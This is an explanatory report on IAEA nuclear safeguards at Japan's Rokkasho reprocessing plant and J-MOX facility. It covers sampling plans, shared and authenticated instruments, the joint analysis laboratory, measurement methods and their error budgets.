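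Inspectors can check far fewer rods at plants that make ordinary reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. Nobody can build a bomb from this uranium without enriching it further, so the IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 within a year. At 4 percent enrichment, that takes nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium. If a rod contains 2 kilograms of uranium (a round figure), a diverter would need about 940 rods, and inspectors would have to check only 32 out of 10,000. The looser goal is reasonable only if the state has no secret enrichment plant, and Lyman doubts that the IAEA can be sure of finding one.

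### The plan for J-MOX

J-MOX is too large, and too automated, for inspectors to stop it every month and sample the containers as they did at PFPF. Chew, Emmer and colleagues (2024), in *J-MOX Project*, describe more than 20 unattended assay systems and more than 50 surveillance cameras, which will send their data automatically to a central server. Durst and colleagues list the equipment planned in 2007, by which the IAEA meant to verify every transfer of MOX between sections of the plant:

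| Material | Planned instruments |
|---|---|
| Powder canisters | One station with neutron and gamma detectors and a camera for the number; a load cell; three detectors for the direction of travel |
| Powder and pellets in process | Nine glove-box stations with neutron and gamma detectors and readers for container numbers |
| Holdup | A permanent system of neutron detectors on the glove boxes |
| Rods | Two systems for rods and another for whole magazines of rods |
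| Assemblies | Two neutron systems with cameras for the numbers |
| Shipping casks | A laser device that checks the cask |
| Scrap and waste | One neutron counter for scrap and one for waste packages |

Several of these are based on PFPF's instruments. The permanent holdup detectors address the 1994 problem most directly, because they can show powder accumulating in a box long before the yearly clean-out. Los Alamos is developing them for the operator, and the IAEA still has to work out how to share the signals and trust them.

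The 2007 plan had about 20 surveillance cameras, not counting those that read numbers, so the total appears to have more than doubled. This increase seems inconsistent with Johnson and Ehinger's regret about the number of cameras at the reprocessing plant.

The material balance alone will still be too imprecise to reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises an operating plan under which J-MOX would make its first fuel, containing 2 tonnes of plutonium, in fiscal 2030. At the IAEA's expected error for such plants, the smallest reliably detectable loss from that amount would be 33 kilograms, about four significant quantities.

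Two kinds of software will analyse the data. One performs near-real-time accountancy, and the other, the Near Real Time System, compares each movement the operator declares with what the instruments recorded. *A Near Real Time System (NRTS) To Semi-automatically Verify The Activities*, by Alessandrello, Bertl and Mingrone, describes the system's use at a plant in Chornobyl, Ukraine, that packs spent fuel for long-term storage. Inspectors and the operator there learn in less than two hours whether the data match the declaration, so the operator can go ahead with a step that is hard to undo, such as welding a canister shut.

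In a trial with real spent fuel, the software automatically verified the filling and welding of a canister with an efficiency of almost 97 percent. That is encouraging, but the plant packs one kind of object in a fixed sequence, while J-MOX will have powder, pellets, rods and assemblies moving at the same time. If 3 percent of the checks there also failed to clear automatically, an inspector would have to resolve 300 of every 10,000 movements.

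The Japanese authorities have tested two of the assay systems with real MOX. One measures whole assemblies without an inspector present and uses neutron detectors to determine their active length. The other has to measure many samples of powder and pellets quickly, and accurately enough to find bias defects. Nagatani, Kawasue and colleagues (2014) report in the summary of *JAEA's Contribution to Development of J-MOX Safeguards System* that both systems met the IAEA's requirements, but they give no accuracy figures there.

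As a rough guide, Durst and colleagues put the accuracy needed to find partial defects at about 5 percent of the plutonium. For an assembly with 9 kilograms, that is 0.45 kilograms, so someone who removed no more than the error would have to take that much from each of about 18 assemblies to collect a significant quantity. Random errors would be unlikely to hide the shortage over 18 measurements, but a wrong calibration could. The assembly system was still undergoing tests at PFPF in 2024.

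### Equipment that ages before the plant opens

Construction of J-MOX began in October 2010 and was supposed to take two years, but it stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Over the next decade, while the regulator applied new safety rules, builders completed a utilities building but little more than the foundations of the main building. Work on the main building resumed in September 2022, with completion due in 2024. The company later delayed completion to fiscal 2027. Its president blamed the length of the regulator's review, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*.

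Even that date may slip, and a finished J-MOX would still need powder from the reprocessing plant. The governor of Aomori, the prefecture that includes Rokkasho, expects the reprocessing plant to be delayed again, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

The delays have disrupted the IAEA's planning. Its original budget assumed a start in 2012, so it had to allow for a decade of inflation, and each further delay means paying the project's staff for longer. The agency first drafted its safeguards approach for the plant in 2006 and was revising it in 2024. It cannot install its equipment until the regulator finishes the relevant safety reviews.

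Meanwhile, Chew and colleagues warn, the operator has to store equipment that has already shipped in conditions that do not degrade it. Hardware may age and software may become outdated before installation, and the IAEA would then have to pay for upgrades or replacements. The cameras are the smallest risk, because the agency can use them at other plants and buy new ones later. The assay systems have no obvious use elsewhere, because they were designed for J-MOX's own containers, rods and assemblies.

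## Sharing instruments between parties that do not trust each other

Ehinger and Johnson list 19 safeguards systems at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The IAEA shares 12 of them with the Japanese state and another five with both the state and the operator. The only instruments it does not share are the portable ones for checking uranium bottles, and the remaining entry is software. J-MOX will also rely on shared equipment. The inspectors therefore get much of their evidence from instruments that the parties they are checking also use, and sometimes own.

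### Why they share, and what each party fears

Glove boxes and shielded cells often have no room for a second set of detectors, and some of the operator's instruments are in places an inspector can't easily reach. Sharing also reduces the radiation dose to inspectors and technicians, and is meant to save money. Johnson and Ehinger write that the IAEA cannot afford to equip a large reprocessing plant on its own, and *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) points out that the agency's budget is not keeping up with its workload. The standard safeguards agreement also obliges the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

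The IAEA worries mainly that someone will feed it false data, or that outsiders will doubt its independence even if the data are genuine. An operator can also evade an instrument more easily if it knows exactly how well the instrument performs or can see when it has failed. The state's inspectorate must likewise reach its conclusions independently of the operator.

The operator worries about losing control of equipment it may need to run the plant. Once the IAEA has checked and sealed a shared instrument, the operator can open it only with an inspector present. IAEA staff must maintain the security-critical parts and approve every software change. The operator may receive some of the data late or never, and the data it hands over may contain trade secrets.

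*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation by specialists from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the IAEA, reports that frustrated partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust these partners want would often let the partners alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA has to treat the partner as a potential adversary unless its director general orders otherwise. When people ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's equipment, Tolk and Zendel write, the only valid answer without adequate protection is "I don't know".

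### The three assurances

Ehinger and Johnson list three assurances that the IAEA needs from joint-use equipment at the reprocessing plant:

1. The data come from a known source, and nobody has altered, removed or substituted them.
2. Nobody can use the shared data to influence what the operator declares to the inspectors.
3. The state cannot use its knowledge of the system, together with the operator, to defeat safeguards or the investigation of a discrepancy.

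Unattended systems also have to be as trustworthy as other safeguards measures. Ehinger and Johnson compare this standard to the one banks and intelligence services apply to sensitive data.

The third assurance is the hardest to give, because the state inevitably learns how the shared systems work. The IAEA therefore has specialists look for weaknesses in a system before approving it. According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), these specialists assume that the opponent is the plant's operator, supported by its government, and knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. A system that passes this test should stay secure even if the state knows its design.

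The IAEA combines several kinds of protection:

| Measure | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Sealed enclosures and protected cable conduit | Someone altering the instrument or its raw signal unnoticed |
| Digital signatures | Someone changing or replacing data after the instrument has signed them |
| Encryption | The operator or state reading the data in transit |
| Delayed release | The operator fitting its declaration to the inspectors' results |
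| Vulnerability tests by a third party | Weaknesses that the designers missed |
| Comparison of related signals | A false reading from one sensor |
| Samples and visits at short notice | False data that pass all the electronic checks |

An instrument signs its data by using a secret key to calculate a code from each reading. Anyone who changes a reading without the key cannot produce the matching code. If the signed record includes the time, nobody can pass off an old reading as a new one.

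But a signature protects data only from the point where the instrument adds it. If someone alters the signal before then, the instrument signs the false reading. At one plant, which Tolk and colleagues do not name, long cables carried raw signals from the sensors to the electronics that digitised them, and the builders had not enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit. Workers had to install several hundred metres of it in the finished building, with sealed junction boxes along the way, and inspectors then had to check the seals regularly. Inspectors generally have to examine all such protective surfaces, which can require scaffolding and an escort from plant staff.

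Most of this would have been unnecessary if the electronics had been next to the sensors, because signed data can travel over unprotected cables. In at least one installation, signed data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers. The IAEA can detect any change to them, but a signature can't stop someone from deleting them.

Authentication also protects an honest operator. If someone else or an error corrupts unprotected data, the operator may be held responsible for a diversion that never happened.

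### Declaring first

The second assurance depends on the rule that the operator declares its inventory before seeing the inspectors' measurements, because an operator who knew the error in a particular result could exploit it.

In an invented example, each batch in a series contains 20 kilograms of plutonium, and the operator knows this exactly. The inspectors' readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 kilograms, and they query any declaration that differs from their reading by more than 0.4 kilograms. If the operator takes 0.4 kilograms from a batch and declares 19.6 without having seen the reading, there is an even chance that the inspectors will query it. The operator would have to do this 20 times to collect 8 kilograms, and its chance of avoiding a query every time is about one in a million.

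If the operator sees the reading first, it can stay just within the limit every time. When the inspectors measure 19.9 kilograms, it can declare 19.5 and take half a kilogram. When they measure 20.1, it can declare 19.7 and take 0.3. It still takes an average of 0.4 kilograms a batch, but the inspectors never query a declaration. Inspectors who looked at all the differences together would soon notice that the declarations were always lower than the measurements, so a careful operator would take less, but it would still never have to explain a large discrepancy.

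Under this rule, inspectors can't share their results until the operator's declaration arrives, so Johnson and Ehinger conclude that the operator has to measure and report as fast as possible. Tolk and colleagues say joint use may not be appropriate if an operator can't run its plant without seeing the data immediately.

The rule also cannot fully protect readings that come from the operator's own sensors, such as the split signals from 80 vessels at the reprocessing plant, because the operator already knows them. The inspectors can still withhold their analysis of these signals and the results of their samples. For these vessels, they have to rely more on comparisons with neighbouring tanks and on samples the operator did not expect.

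### Waste drums and glove boxes

The IAEA dropped a plan to share the operator's Waste Drum Assay System at the reprocessing plant. The system uses neutrons and gamma rays to measure plutonium in drums of low-level waste from the MOX powder line. Ehinger and Johnson report that the cost of authenticating it could not be justified. The operator still bases its declarations on the system, and inspectors check those declarations by measuring randomly chosen drums with their own gamma-ray detector, whose software does not need the operator's figures for the isotopes.

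This was a sensible trade because the drums can be brought to the detector, and a random sample works as well for drums as for fuel rods. The inspectors spend more time at the plant, but they no longer have to prove that nobody has tampered with the operator's machine.

The glove boxes at J-MOX are a harder case. The operator will own their permanent holdup detectors, the Glove Box Unattended Assay and Monitoring system. Chew and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the IAEA still had to determine how to split the signals securely and authenticate the data, so that it could reach its own conclusions. It had asked for American help to find a cheaper way to do this while keeping control over how the detectors are authenticated.

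A glove box cannot be moved to an inspector's detector, and a sample would not show how much powder is inside because the powder is spread over the equipment. A second permanent set of detectors would need space around the same boxes, and the comparable system at the reprocessing plant has 142 detectors. The stakes are also higher than with low-level waste, since Tokai's glove boxes held 70 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA therefore has much more reason to pay for authentication here than it had for the drums.

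An ordinary cable splitter leaves the two parties' electronics connected, so one party could disturb the signal that the other receives. DeRoller, Poland and Chapman (2015), in *Data Splitter for Joint Use with Oversight Agencies*, describe a device for neutron counters that isolates the two outputs from each other. They tried to make counts disappear from the IAEA's output by interfering with the circuit, and failed. But the device was only a demonstration, and its input and output cables were unprotected.

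Sandia developed a similar device for digital data, the Enhanced Data Authentication System. It taps the line between an operator's instrument and computer and sends the inspectors a signed and encrypted copy of the data. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) describes a nine-month trial at Springfields, a British plant that makes uranium fuel. One unit was attached to a barcode scanner and another to a scale at an entrance for uranium cylinders. The units recorded 698 barcode readings and 663 weighings, and all the copied data matched the operator's records. The operator was satisfied that the devices had not interfered with its work.

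The trial shows that a device can copy data accurately without interfering, but not that the data were true. The unit copied the output of the weighing terminal, so a falsified scale would have given both parties the same wrong weight. Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, therefore presents the system as an addition to independent instruments, not a replacement for them.

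The two parties' requirements can also conflict. The operator wants a device that only receives data, while the inspectors want a perfect copy of that data. A receive-only device cannot make the instrument resend a garbled message, so in theory it could record part of a barcode incorrectly. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that months of tests never produced such an error. They also warn that combining harmless-looking data can reveal sensitive information. An observer could use barcodes and weights alone to estimate how much uranium the plant processes and which cylinders are inside.

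### Would separate instruments have been cheaper?

The LASCAR forum recommended shared instruments partly to save money. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been more practical and less expensive for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, because authentication would have cost less. They add that physical constraints in a plant will always force the parties to share some systems, but they advise giving each party its own instruments wherever possible.

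They give no figures, so nobody can check the comparison from their account. Much of the extra cost came from bad timing, because most of the installed systems were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised the total cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson say that early consultation and proper vulnerability tests would have prevented this. *Authentication of Operator-Designed Monitoring Systems* (Sonnier, Mangan and colleagues, 1989) had already discussed how the IAEA could trust systems that operators designed.

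An instrument that the IAEA owns still needs protection, because it spends most of its life in a building that the operator controls. Johnson and Ehinger want outside vulnerability tests for the IAEA's own systems too. Ownership gives the agency control over the design from the beginning, and fewer disputes over repairs and access to data. Good planning could achieve some of these benefits with shared equipment.

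J-MOX is a test of this. The IAEA chose extensive sharing there despite its experience at the reprocessing plant. Since 2006, a joint committee has had to approve the requirements, designs and test results for shared equipment before work moves to the next stage. This should avoid many of the retrofits that were needed earlier. But the problem of the glove-box signals was still unsolved 18 years later, which suggests that early planning does not make authentication easy.

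### Who distrusts whom

At Rokkasho, the formal distrust is mainly on the IAEA's side, because it has to guard against Japan whatever it thinks of the country's record. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), the IAEA presented its latest safeguards conclusion for Japan in June 2026. Responding to the underlying report, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna welcomed another favourable finding and called Japan a "model state" of safeguards implementation. Past favourable findings do not exempt J-MOX from the IAEA's rules for joint-use equipment.

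Japan takes precautions too, but mostly against accidents and leaks of information. Sensitive design documents stay at the plant under the seals of both the IAEA and the state, and the inspectors' computers are meant to stay separate from the plant's control systems. Japan does not treat the IAEA as an adversary that might use its instruments to spy or sabotage. It lets the agency keep sealed equipment, which Japanese staff may not open alone, inside a plutonium plant. The two also cooperate more closely than the formal rules might suggest. In January 2024, a specialist who had worked on J-MOX for the operator joined the IAEA's team, where he helps review technical documents and drawings.

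Two rival states would each need protection from the other's equipment, a problem that Japan and the IAEA largely avoid. The inspecting state would want sole access to its instruments so that the host could not alter them. The host would want to open them to check for hidden transmitters or anything that could disrupt production. At a fab, the host would also need to protect its manufacturing secrets.

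The Springfields device addresses part of this problem. The plant operator required that inspectors never be able to manipulate the operator's instruments through the connection, and Sandia's engineers tested this by trying to send data back down the line. But such a test reassures a host only if the host trusts the testers and knows that the installed device is identical to the one they tested.

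Rivals could also agree to sign the data without encrypting them, so that the host could read everything the instrument sent but not change it. The host would then see the results immediately, which conflicts with the rule that the host declares first. The instrument would have to hold the data until the declaration arrived, and both sides would have to be sure that it was holding them.

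## The jointly run laboratory at Rokkasho

At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the IAEA and Japan share a laboratory as well as instruments. Manometers measure how much liquid a tank holds, but determining how much plutonium the liquid contains requires analysing a sample. The operator does this in its own laboratory and declares the result. Analysts from the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center check it in the joint laboratory, inside the plant's analysis building.

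Without the on-site laboratory, the IAEA would have to send every sample to its laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The LASCAR forum expected working on site to save time and shipping costs, and Ehinger and Johnson report that it also leaves less opportunity for tampering. Analysts can work with larger portions than the dried samples that go to Austria, and can return their waste to the plant. The operator's staff also spend less time preparing samples and filling in shipping papers.

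### From the tank to the laboratory

Each sample travels in a jug, which consists of a plastic vial inside a protective cartridge. The vial contains almost no air, so it sucks in liquid when a needle pierces its seal. In the system that Ehinger and Johnson describe, a sample is taken like this:

1. The inspectors load empty jugs into a feeding machine and give the operator a sampling schedule.
2. On the operator's command, the machine sends a jug through aluminium tubes to one of 23 sampling benches in six buildings. Air pressure moves it at 20 metres a second.
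3. The bench, which can serve up to 24 tanks, fills the vial through the needle for the chosen tank.
4. The jug travels back through the tubes to the joint laboratory.

The operator owns the benches and tubes, so the inspectors need evidence that nobody has swapped the jug or its contents. They have installed their own passage detectors at important points along the tubes. These record when each jug passes, how long it takes to travel between the feeding machine, the bench and the laboratory, and whether a filled jug goes to the joint laboratory or the operator's. On a hypothetical 300-metre route, the trip should take 15 seconds, so a stop to change the contents would show up as a delay.

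The detectors track the jug but not the pipe that feeds the needle. If the operator connected that pipe to a different tank, a genuine jug would arrive on time with the wrong solution in it. The system is supposed to confirm that each bench is still connected to the declared tanks. But none of the components that Ehinger and Johnson describe monitors the pipe, so this confirmation probably depends on the inspectors' earlier checks of the pipework. The laboratory also has a density meter, and inspectors could compare its reading with the density their manometers recorded in the tank.

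### Hybrid K-edge densitometry

The laboratory prefers to measure most samples with X-rays. Kim, Bosko and Nakazawa explain in *A rapid determination of high concentration Pu in safeguards samples* that this is quick and reasonably accurate, and leaves the sample intact.

The method relies on a sudden change in how atoms absorb X-rays. An X-ray can knock an electron out of an atom's innermost shell, the K shell, only if it has enough energy. The threshold, or K-edge, is about 116 kiloelectronvolts for uranium and 122 for plutonium. Just above its threshold, an element absorbs far more X-rays than just below it. In a 2-centimetre layer of solution with 200 grams of uranium per litre, roughly four times as many X-rays get through just below uranium's threshold as just above it. The size of the drop gives the concentration:

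uranium concentration = ln(share transmitted just below the edge ÷ share transmitted just above it) ÷ (k × thickness of the layer)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant for uranium. Analysts check k with solutions of known concentration. Other elements in the sample hardly affect the result, because their absorption barely changes over such a narrow range of energies.

Dissolved spent fuel contains too little plutonium for the plutonium edge to stand out, so the instrument makes a second measurement, which is why it is called hybrid. Atoms that have lost an inner electron emit X-rays with energies specific to their element, and the relative strength of the plutonium and uranium X-rays gives the ratio of plutonium to uranium. If the solution has 200 grams of uranium per litre and one gram of plutonium for every 100 grams of uranium, it has 2 grams of plutonium per litre.

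The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainties that a typical laboratory should be able to achieve on one sample under normal conditions. The agency bases most of these values on more than 30 years of records of operators and inspectors measuring the same material. For dissolved spent fuel, the target for the hybrid method is a standard deviation of 0.28 percent for uranium and 0.94 percent for plutonium. These targets assume three measurements taking 50 minutes to two and a half hours in total. In purified solutions with more than 40 grams of plutonium per litre, analysts can measure plutonium's own absorption edge, and the plutonium target falls to 0.42 percent.

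### Isotope dilution mass spectrometry

In the slower and more accurate method, the analyst adds a known amount of plutonium with a different mix of isotopes, called a spike, and lets it mix completely with the sample. A mass spectrometer then measures the ratio of the isotopes, which the analyst uses to calculate how much plutonium was in the sample. This is similar to estimating the number of fish in a pond by releasing tagged fish and seeing what share of a later catch has tags.

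Suppose a portion of the sample contains plutonium-239 but no plutonium-242, and the analyst adds exactly 1 milligram of plutonium-242. If the mixture then has three times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-242 by weight, the portion contained 3 milligrams of plutonium-239. Real samples contain some of each isotope, so the analyst also measures an unspiked portion and corrects for the plutonium-242 that was already there.

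The strength of this method is that losses after mixing do not affect the result. If the analyst spills half of the mixture, the ratio in the other half stays the same. The accuracy of the result depends mainly on how well the analyst weighed the sample, how well the spike is known, and how well the spectrometer measures the ratio. The spectrometer heats the sample until its atoms evaporate and become electrically charged, accelerates them, and bends their paths with a magnet. The paths of lighter atoms bend more, which separates the isotopes.

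A mass spectrometer cannot easily distinguish atoms of different elements that have nearly the same mass, such as uranium-238 and plutonium-238, or americium-241 and plutonium-241. Analysts therefore have to separate the elements chemically first, which Kim and colleagues describe as cumbersome and time-consuming. For plutonium samples handled in a shielded cell, the target is 0.28 percent if the analyst doesn't dilute the sample or the spike, and 0.42 percent otherwise.

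### How the errors add up

To find the amount of plutonium in the input tank, inspectors combine a volume, a sample and an analysis, each with its own error. The IAEA gives these targets for a modern plant:

| Step | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the tank's volume | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Drawing the sample | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Measuring plutonium by hybrid K-edge | 0.8% | 0.5% |
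| Measuring plutonium by isotope dilution | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If the errors are independent, the total error for one tank is about 1 percent with the hybrid method and 0.5 percent with isotope dilution. If the systematic errors stayed the same all year, they would amount to about 44 kilograms of plutonium on a flow of 8 tonnes with the hybrid method, and 24 kilograms with isotope dilution. Isotope dilution therefore cuts the annual error almost in half, but the input measurements alone would still leave an error of three significant quantities.

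With isotope dilution, drawing the sample contributes as much systematic error as analysing it. The IAEA attributes the sampling error to evaporation in samplers that use air to lift the liquid. The plutonium stays behind when liquid evaporates, so the sample is more concentrated than the liquid in the tank. Ehinger and Johnson list evaporation among the effects that designers of future sampling systems should re-examine. A second laboratory would not necessarily reveal this error, because the operator's samples come from the same sampling system, and both parties could measure their samples perfectly but agree on a concentration that is too high.

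### Two inspectorates in the same rooms

The laboratory began operating in December 2004 as a facility of Japan's science ministry and now belongs to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, according to a June 2026 brochure from the Nuclear Material Control Center. The centre runs it with the IAEA. The centre's budget for inspections and analysis throughout Japan is 3.48 billion yen in fiscal 2026, which covers much more than this laboratory. Ehinger and Johnson warn that a joint laboratory can be expensive to build and operate, and that the parties should agree early on who pays. They do not say how the costs are split at Rokkasho.

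The centre is also responsible for safety. The laboratory's safety rules and licence application require its director to ensure that IAEA staff obey Japanese law and the laboratory's rules. The application lists 45 technicians, 35 of whom have at least ten years' experience with nuclear material. The laboratory has five shielded cells and 16 glove boxes, six of them for mass spectrometry.

The laboratory depends on the operator because it shares its ventilation with the plant and sends its liquid waste there. Analysts generally have to stop work if the air pressure in a cell or glove box leaves the normal range, so the operator could interrupt the inspectors' analyses without touching a sample or an instrument.

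Both inspectorates were involved before the first samples arrived. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004) describes how the centre tested the installed equipment together with IAEA staff. This let the agency check instruments it would later have to rely on.

The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Missions of the NMCC* states that the two parties analyse samples independently so that each can reach its own conclusion. Ehinger and Johnson add that this requires an unbroken record of each sample and analysis, control over every measuring system and its software, and agreement on which data the IAEA shares with the state. Controlling what is shared is awkward in a joint laboratory because the operator should not learn an inspector's result before making its declaration, but the state's analysts may be working at the next bench.

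Software converts X-ray counts and isotope ratios into amounts of plutonium. If someone raised a calibration constant so that every result came out 1 percent too low, nobody would see anything wrong with the samples or the detectors. An inspector could guard against this by keeping the raw data and recalculating the results on a separate computer. Measuring a reference solution of known concentration would also reveal the altered constant, unless the software treated reference solutions differently.

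Even without tampering, two analysts who use the same machine can get the same wrong answer. If the IAEA and the centre share a machine, their separate reports therefore don't provide two independent measurements. Using a second instrument or method in the laboratory helps, and measuring a duplicate sample at Seibersdorf helps more, because the machine, the staff and the building are all different.

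Raptis, Duhamel and colleagues (2013) compared the two laboratories' measurements directly in *Measurement of non-separated U/Pu samples*. They prepared mixtures of uranium and plutonium and measured them at both sites to see whether analysts could skip the chemical separation. For the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which matters most at Rokkasho, the results were within 0.01 percent of the certified value even with 100 times as much uranium as plutonium. Interference from plutonium-238 made the uranium ratio less reliable. Both laboratories used the same model of spectrometer, so the study could not rule out a flaw common to that model, but the agreement with certified values makes a large one unlikely.

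The Nuclear Material Control Center also lists a "three-comparison" of chemical analyses among its joint activities with the IAEA, which presumably compares the results of the operator, the state and the agency. A third result is useful when the first two disagree. If the operator declares 2.00 grams per litre and the IAEA finds 1.94, either could be wrong. If the centre also finds 1.94 using a different instrument, the declaration is more likely to be the one that is wrong.

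According to an IAEA fact sheet (2012), samples arrive at Seibersdorf in anonymous containers with bar codes, and the analysts do not know which country they came from. The joint laboratory cannot copy this protection, because its analysts know that every sample comes from the Rokkasho plant. The inspectors could still hide which tank a sample came from, or add reference solutions without telling the analysts.

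### How many samples it handles

In 2012 the laboratory analysed about 80 samples a year, and the IAEA expected it to be able to handle 350 a year once the plant was fully operational. Seibersdorf then analysed about 600 samples of nuclear material a year. Kim and colleagues used 256 samples collected at Rokkasho between 2010 and 2017, so the laboratory must have received an average of at least 32 a year.

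The laboratory has not yet had to work at the planned rate. Under the Nuclear Material Control Center's plan for fiscal 2026, its staff are to prepare for the reprocessing plant's completion and review what they learned during the earlier trials with spent fuel. Once the plant is complete, analysts who have handled a few dozen samples a year would have to handle nearly one a day, and inspectors would need the first results within days.

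Even 350 samples is not many for such a large plant. If the inspectors used all of them for the 36 interim checks a year, each check would get fewer than ten, with none left for incoming fuel or finished products. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) reports that the operator's laboratory analyses thousands of samples. The joint laboratory can therefore check only some of the operator's results, and the inspectors have to choose samples so that the operator can't predict them. The plant's inflexible sampling system makes this harder.

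### When the laboratory cannot do the work

The most likely problem is that one instrument breaks. If the K-edge instrument failed, every sample meant for it would need isotope dilution, which requires a chemical separation that could delay the results too long. Kim and colleagues developed a quicker alternative that skips the separation. The mass spectrometer measures plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, whose signals do not overlap with those of uranium or americium, and a gamma-ray detector measures plutonium-238 and plutonium-241.

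They tried this on 182 samples of pure plutonium and 74 mixtures with one to two parts uranium per part plutonium. The results differed from those of ordinary isotope dilution by no more than 0.15 percent for the pure samples and 0.10 percent for the mixtures. This is good evidence that the method works for purified solutions, but none of the samples was dissolved spent fuel, which contains around 100 times as much uranium as plutonium, along with fission products that emit intense gamma rays. The method would probably not replace the K-edge instrument for the input tank.

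A fire or a contamination accident could close the whole laboratory. In *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2023), Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, who all work for the plant's operator, consider it impractical to ship the samples elsewhere while the plant is running, because there would be too many and each would need preparation. The operator therefore decided to work with the IAEA and the Japan Safeguards Office on a plan to analyse the inspectors' samples in its own laboratory.

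They acknowledge that the operator's laboratory was not designed for this and that authenticating the samples and procedures would be difficult. The plan also weakens the inspectors' independence more than sharing a laboratory with the state does. The operator's laboratory produces the figures that inspectors have to check, so a calibration error in one of its instruments could appear in both the declaration and the inspectors' result, and the two would agree. An operator who wanted to cheat would also control the building, its equipment and most of the people there, and could create the emergency by shutting down the ventilation that the joint laboratory shares with the plant.

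Inspectors know how the operator's laboratory works. Since 2012 the IAEA and the Japanese authorities have reviewed its quality system, watched demonstrations and compared its results with those of other laboratories. Sato and colleagues report that the reviews led to recommended improvements. Such reviews can show that a laboratory is competent, but not that it would report results honestly during a diversion.

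The backup would be more convincing if inspectors brought their own spikes and reference solutions, watched each analysis and sealed part of every sample. They could then measure the sealed portions when the joint laboratory reopened, or send a few to Seibersdorf. In a long closure they would still miss the one-month goal, but the operator would know that inspectors might discover a false result later. For a closure of a week or two, the plan seems a reasonable compromise.

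### Euratom's own laboratories

Euratom, the European nuclear community, also put laboratories inside reprocessing plants, at Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France, but staffed them with its own people. *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010) traces the decision to the early 1990s, when Euratom concluded that shipping samples to a central laboratory would be too slow and expensive. Both laboratories opened around 2000. Their analysts came from the European Commission's institute in Karlsruhe, which had developed the hybrid K-edge method for the small reprocessing plant nearby.

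The Sellafield laboratory cost £5.1 million and could analyse up to 1,000 samples a year, with results within 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It was built for Euratom's inspectors, and reprocessing was its main source of samples, but Britain has since left Euratom and Sellafield has stopped reprocessing.

La Hague's laboratory is still in use. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, two or three analysts travel there each week for about 45 weeks a year. They have analysed around 15,000 samples in more than two decades, or roughly 650 to 700 a year, about twice the number planned for Rokkasho. The Rokkasho laboratory does not yet have such a record of routine work at a large operating plant.

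The analysts use the hybrid method for most samples and get results within a few days. They check about 10 percent of the samples by isotope dilution, as well as any sample where their result differs from the operator's declaration. To calibrate the X-ray instruments, they make reference solutions from leftover samples and certify them by isotope dilution. The accuracy of the hybrid method therefore depends on isotope dilution, which is slower, and an error in the spike could affect both.

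Casteleyn and colleagues report that accuracy improved from about 1 percent to better than 0.1 percent over the first ten years. This probably applies only to isotope dilution, because the Joint Research Centre gives an error of about 0.1 percent for that method but only "better than 1%" for the hybrid method, which handles most of the samples.

Euratom's arrangement is simpler than Rokkasho's because one inspectorate employs all the analysts. They don't have to protect their results from a colleague who works for the state, or negotiate control of the software. But they still work on the operator's site and need the operator's cooperation. Euratom also has to keep sending specialists to a remote site, while much of the staff at Rokkasho is local.

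### Why a millilitre is enough

All these laboratories rely on a small part of a well-mixed liquid having the same composition as the whole. For solution from the input tank, the IAEA recommends two samples of just 1 millilitre each. At 2 grams of plutonium per litre, a millilitre contains 2 milligrams, or about 5 billion billion atoms. That is so many that chance would change the plutonium content of a sample by less than one part in a billion. This variation doesn't depend on the size of the tank, so a millilitre can represent 20,000 litres of well-mixed solution as accurately as 20 litres.

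The sampling error of 0.3 percent must therefore come from other causes, such as imperfect mixing. Inspectors need to know how the operator stirs the tank and for how long, because plutonium might be more concentrated at the bottom than at the top. Two samples that disagree would reveal poor mixing, but samples from the same depth could agree and still be wrong. Stirring also does not spread undissolved particles evenly. If the operator filters them out before analysis, as happened at Karlsruhe, the result leaves out their plutonium.

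Sampling error in solid waste depends heavily on how well the material is mixed. For dirty MOX scrap, the IAEA puts the random sampling error at 10 percent, even though it recommends two samples of 10 grams each. Even the most accurate mass spectrometer cannot correct for a sample that differs from the rest of the can. Finished chips present a similar problem, because each one can differ from the next and an inspector cannot mix them before sampling.

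## Inspectors on site, on call and at random

At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, detectors can show that a sample jug went straight from the sampling bench to the laboratory, but an inspector still has to trace the pipe that filled it in person. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, yet Ehinger and Johnson call the observations of well-trained on-site inspectors "the most valuable resource".

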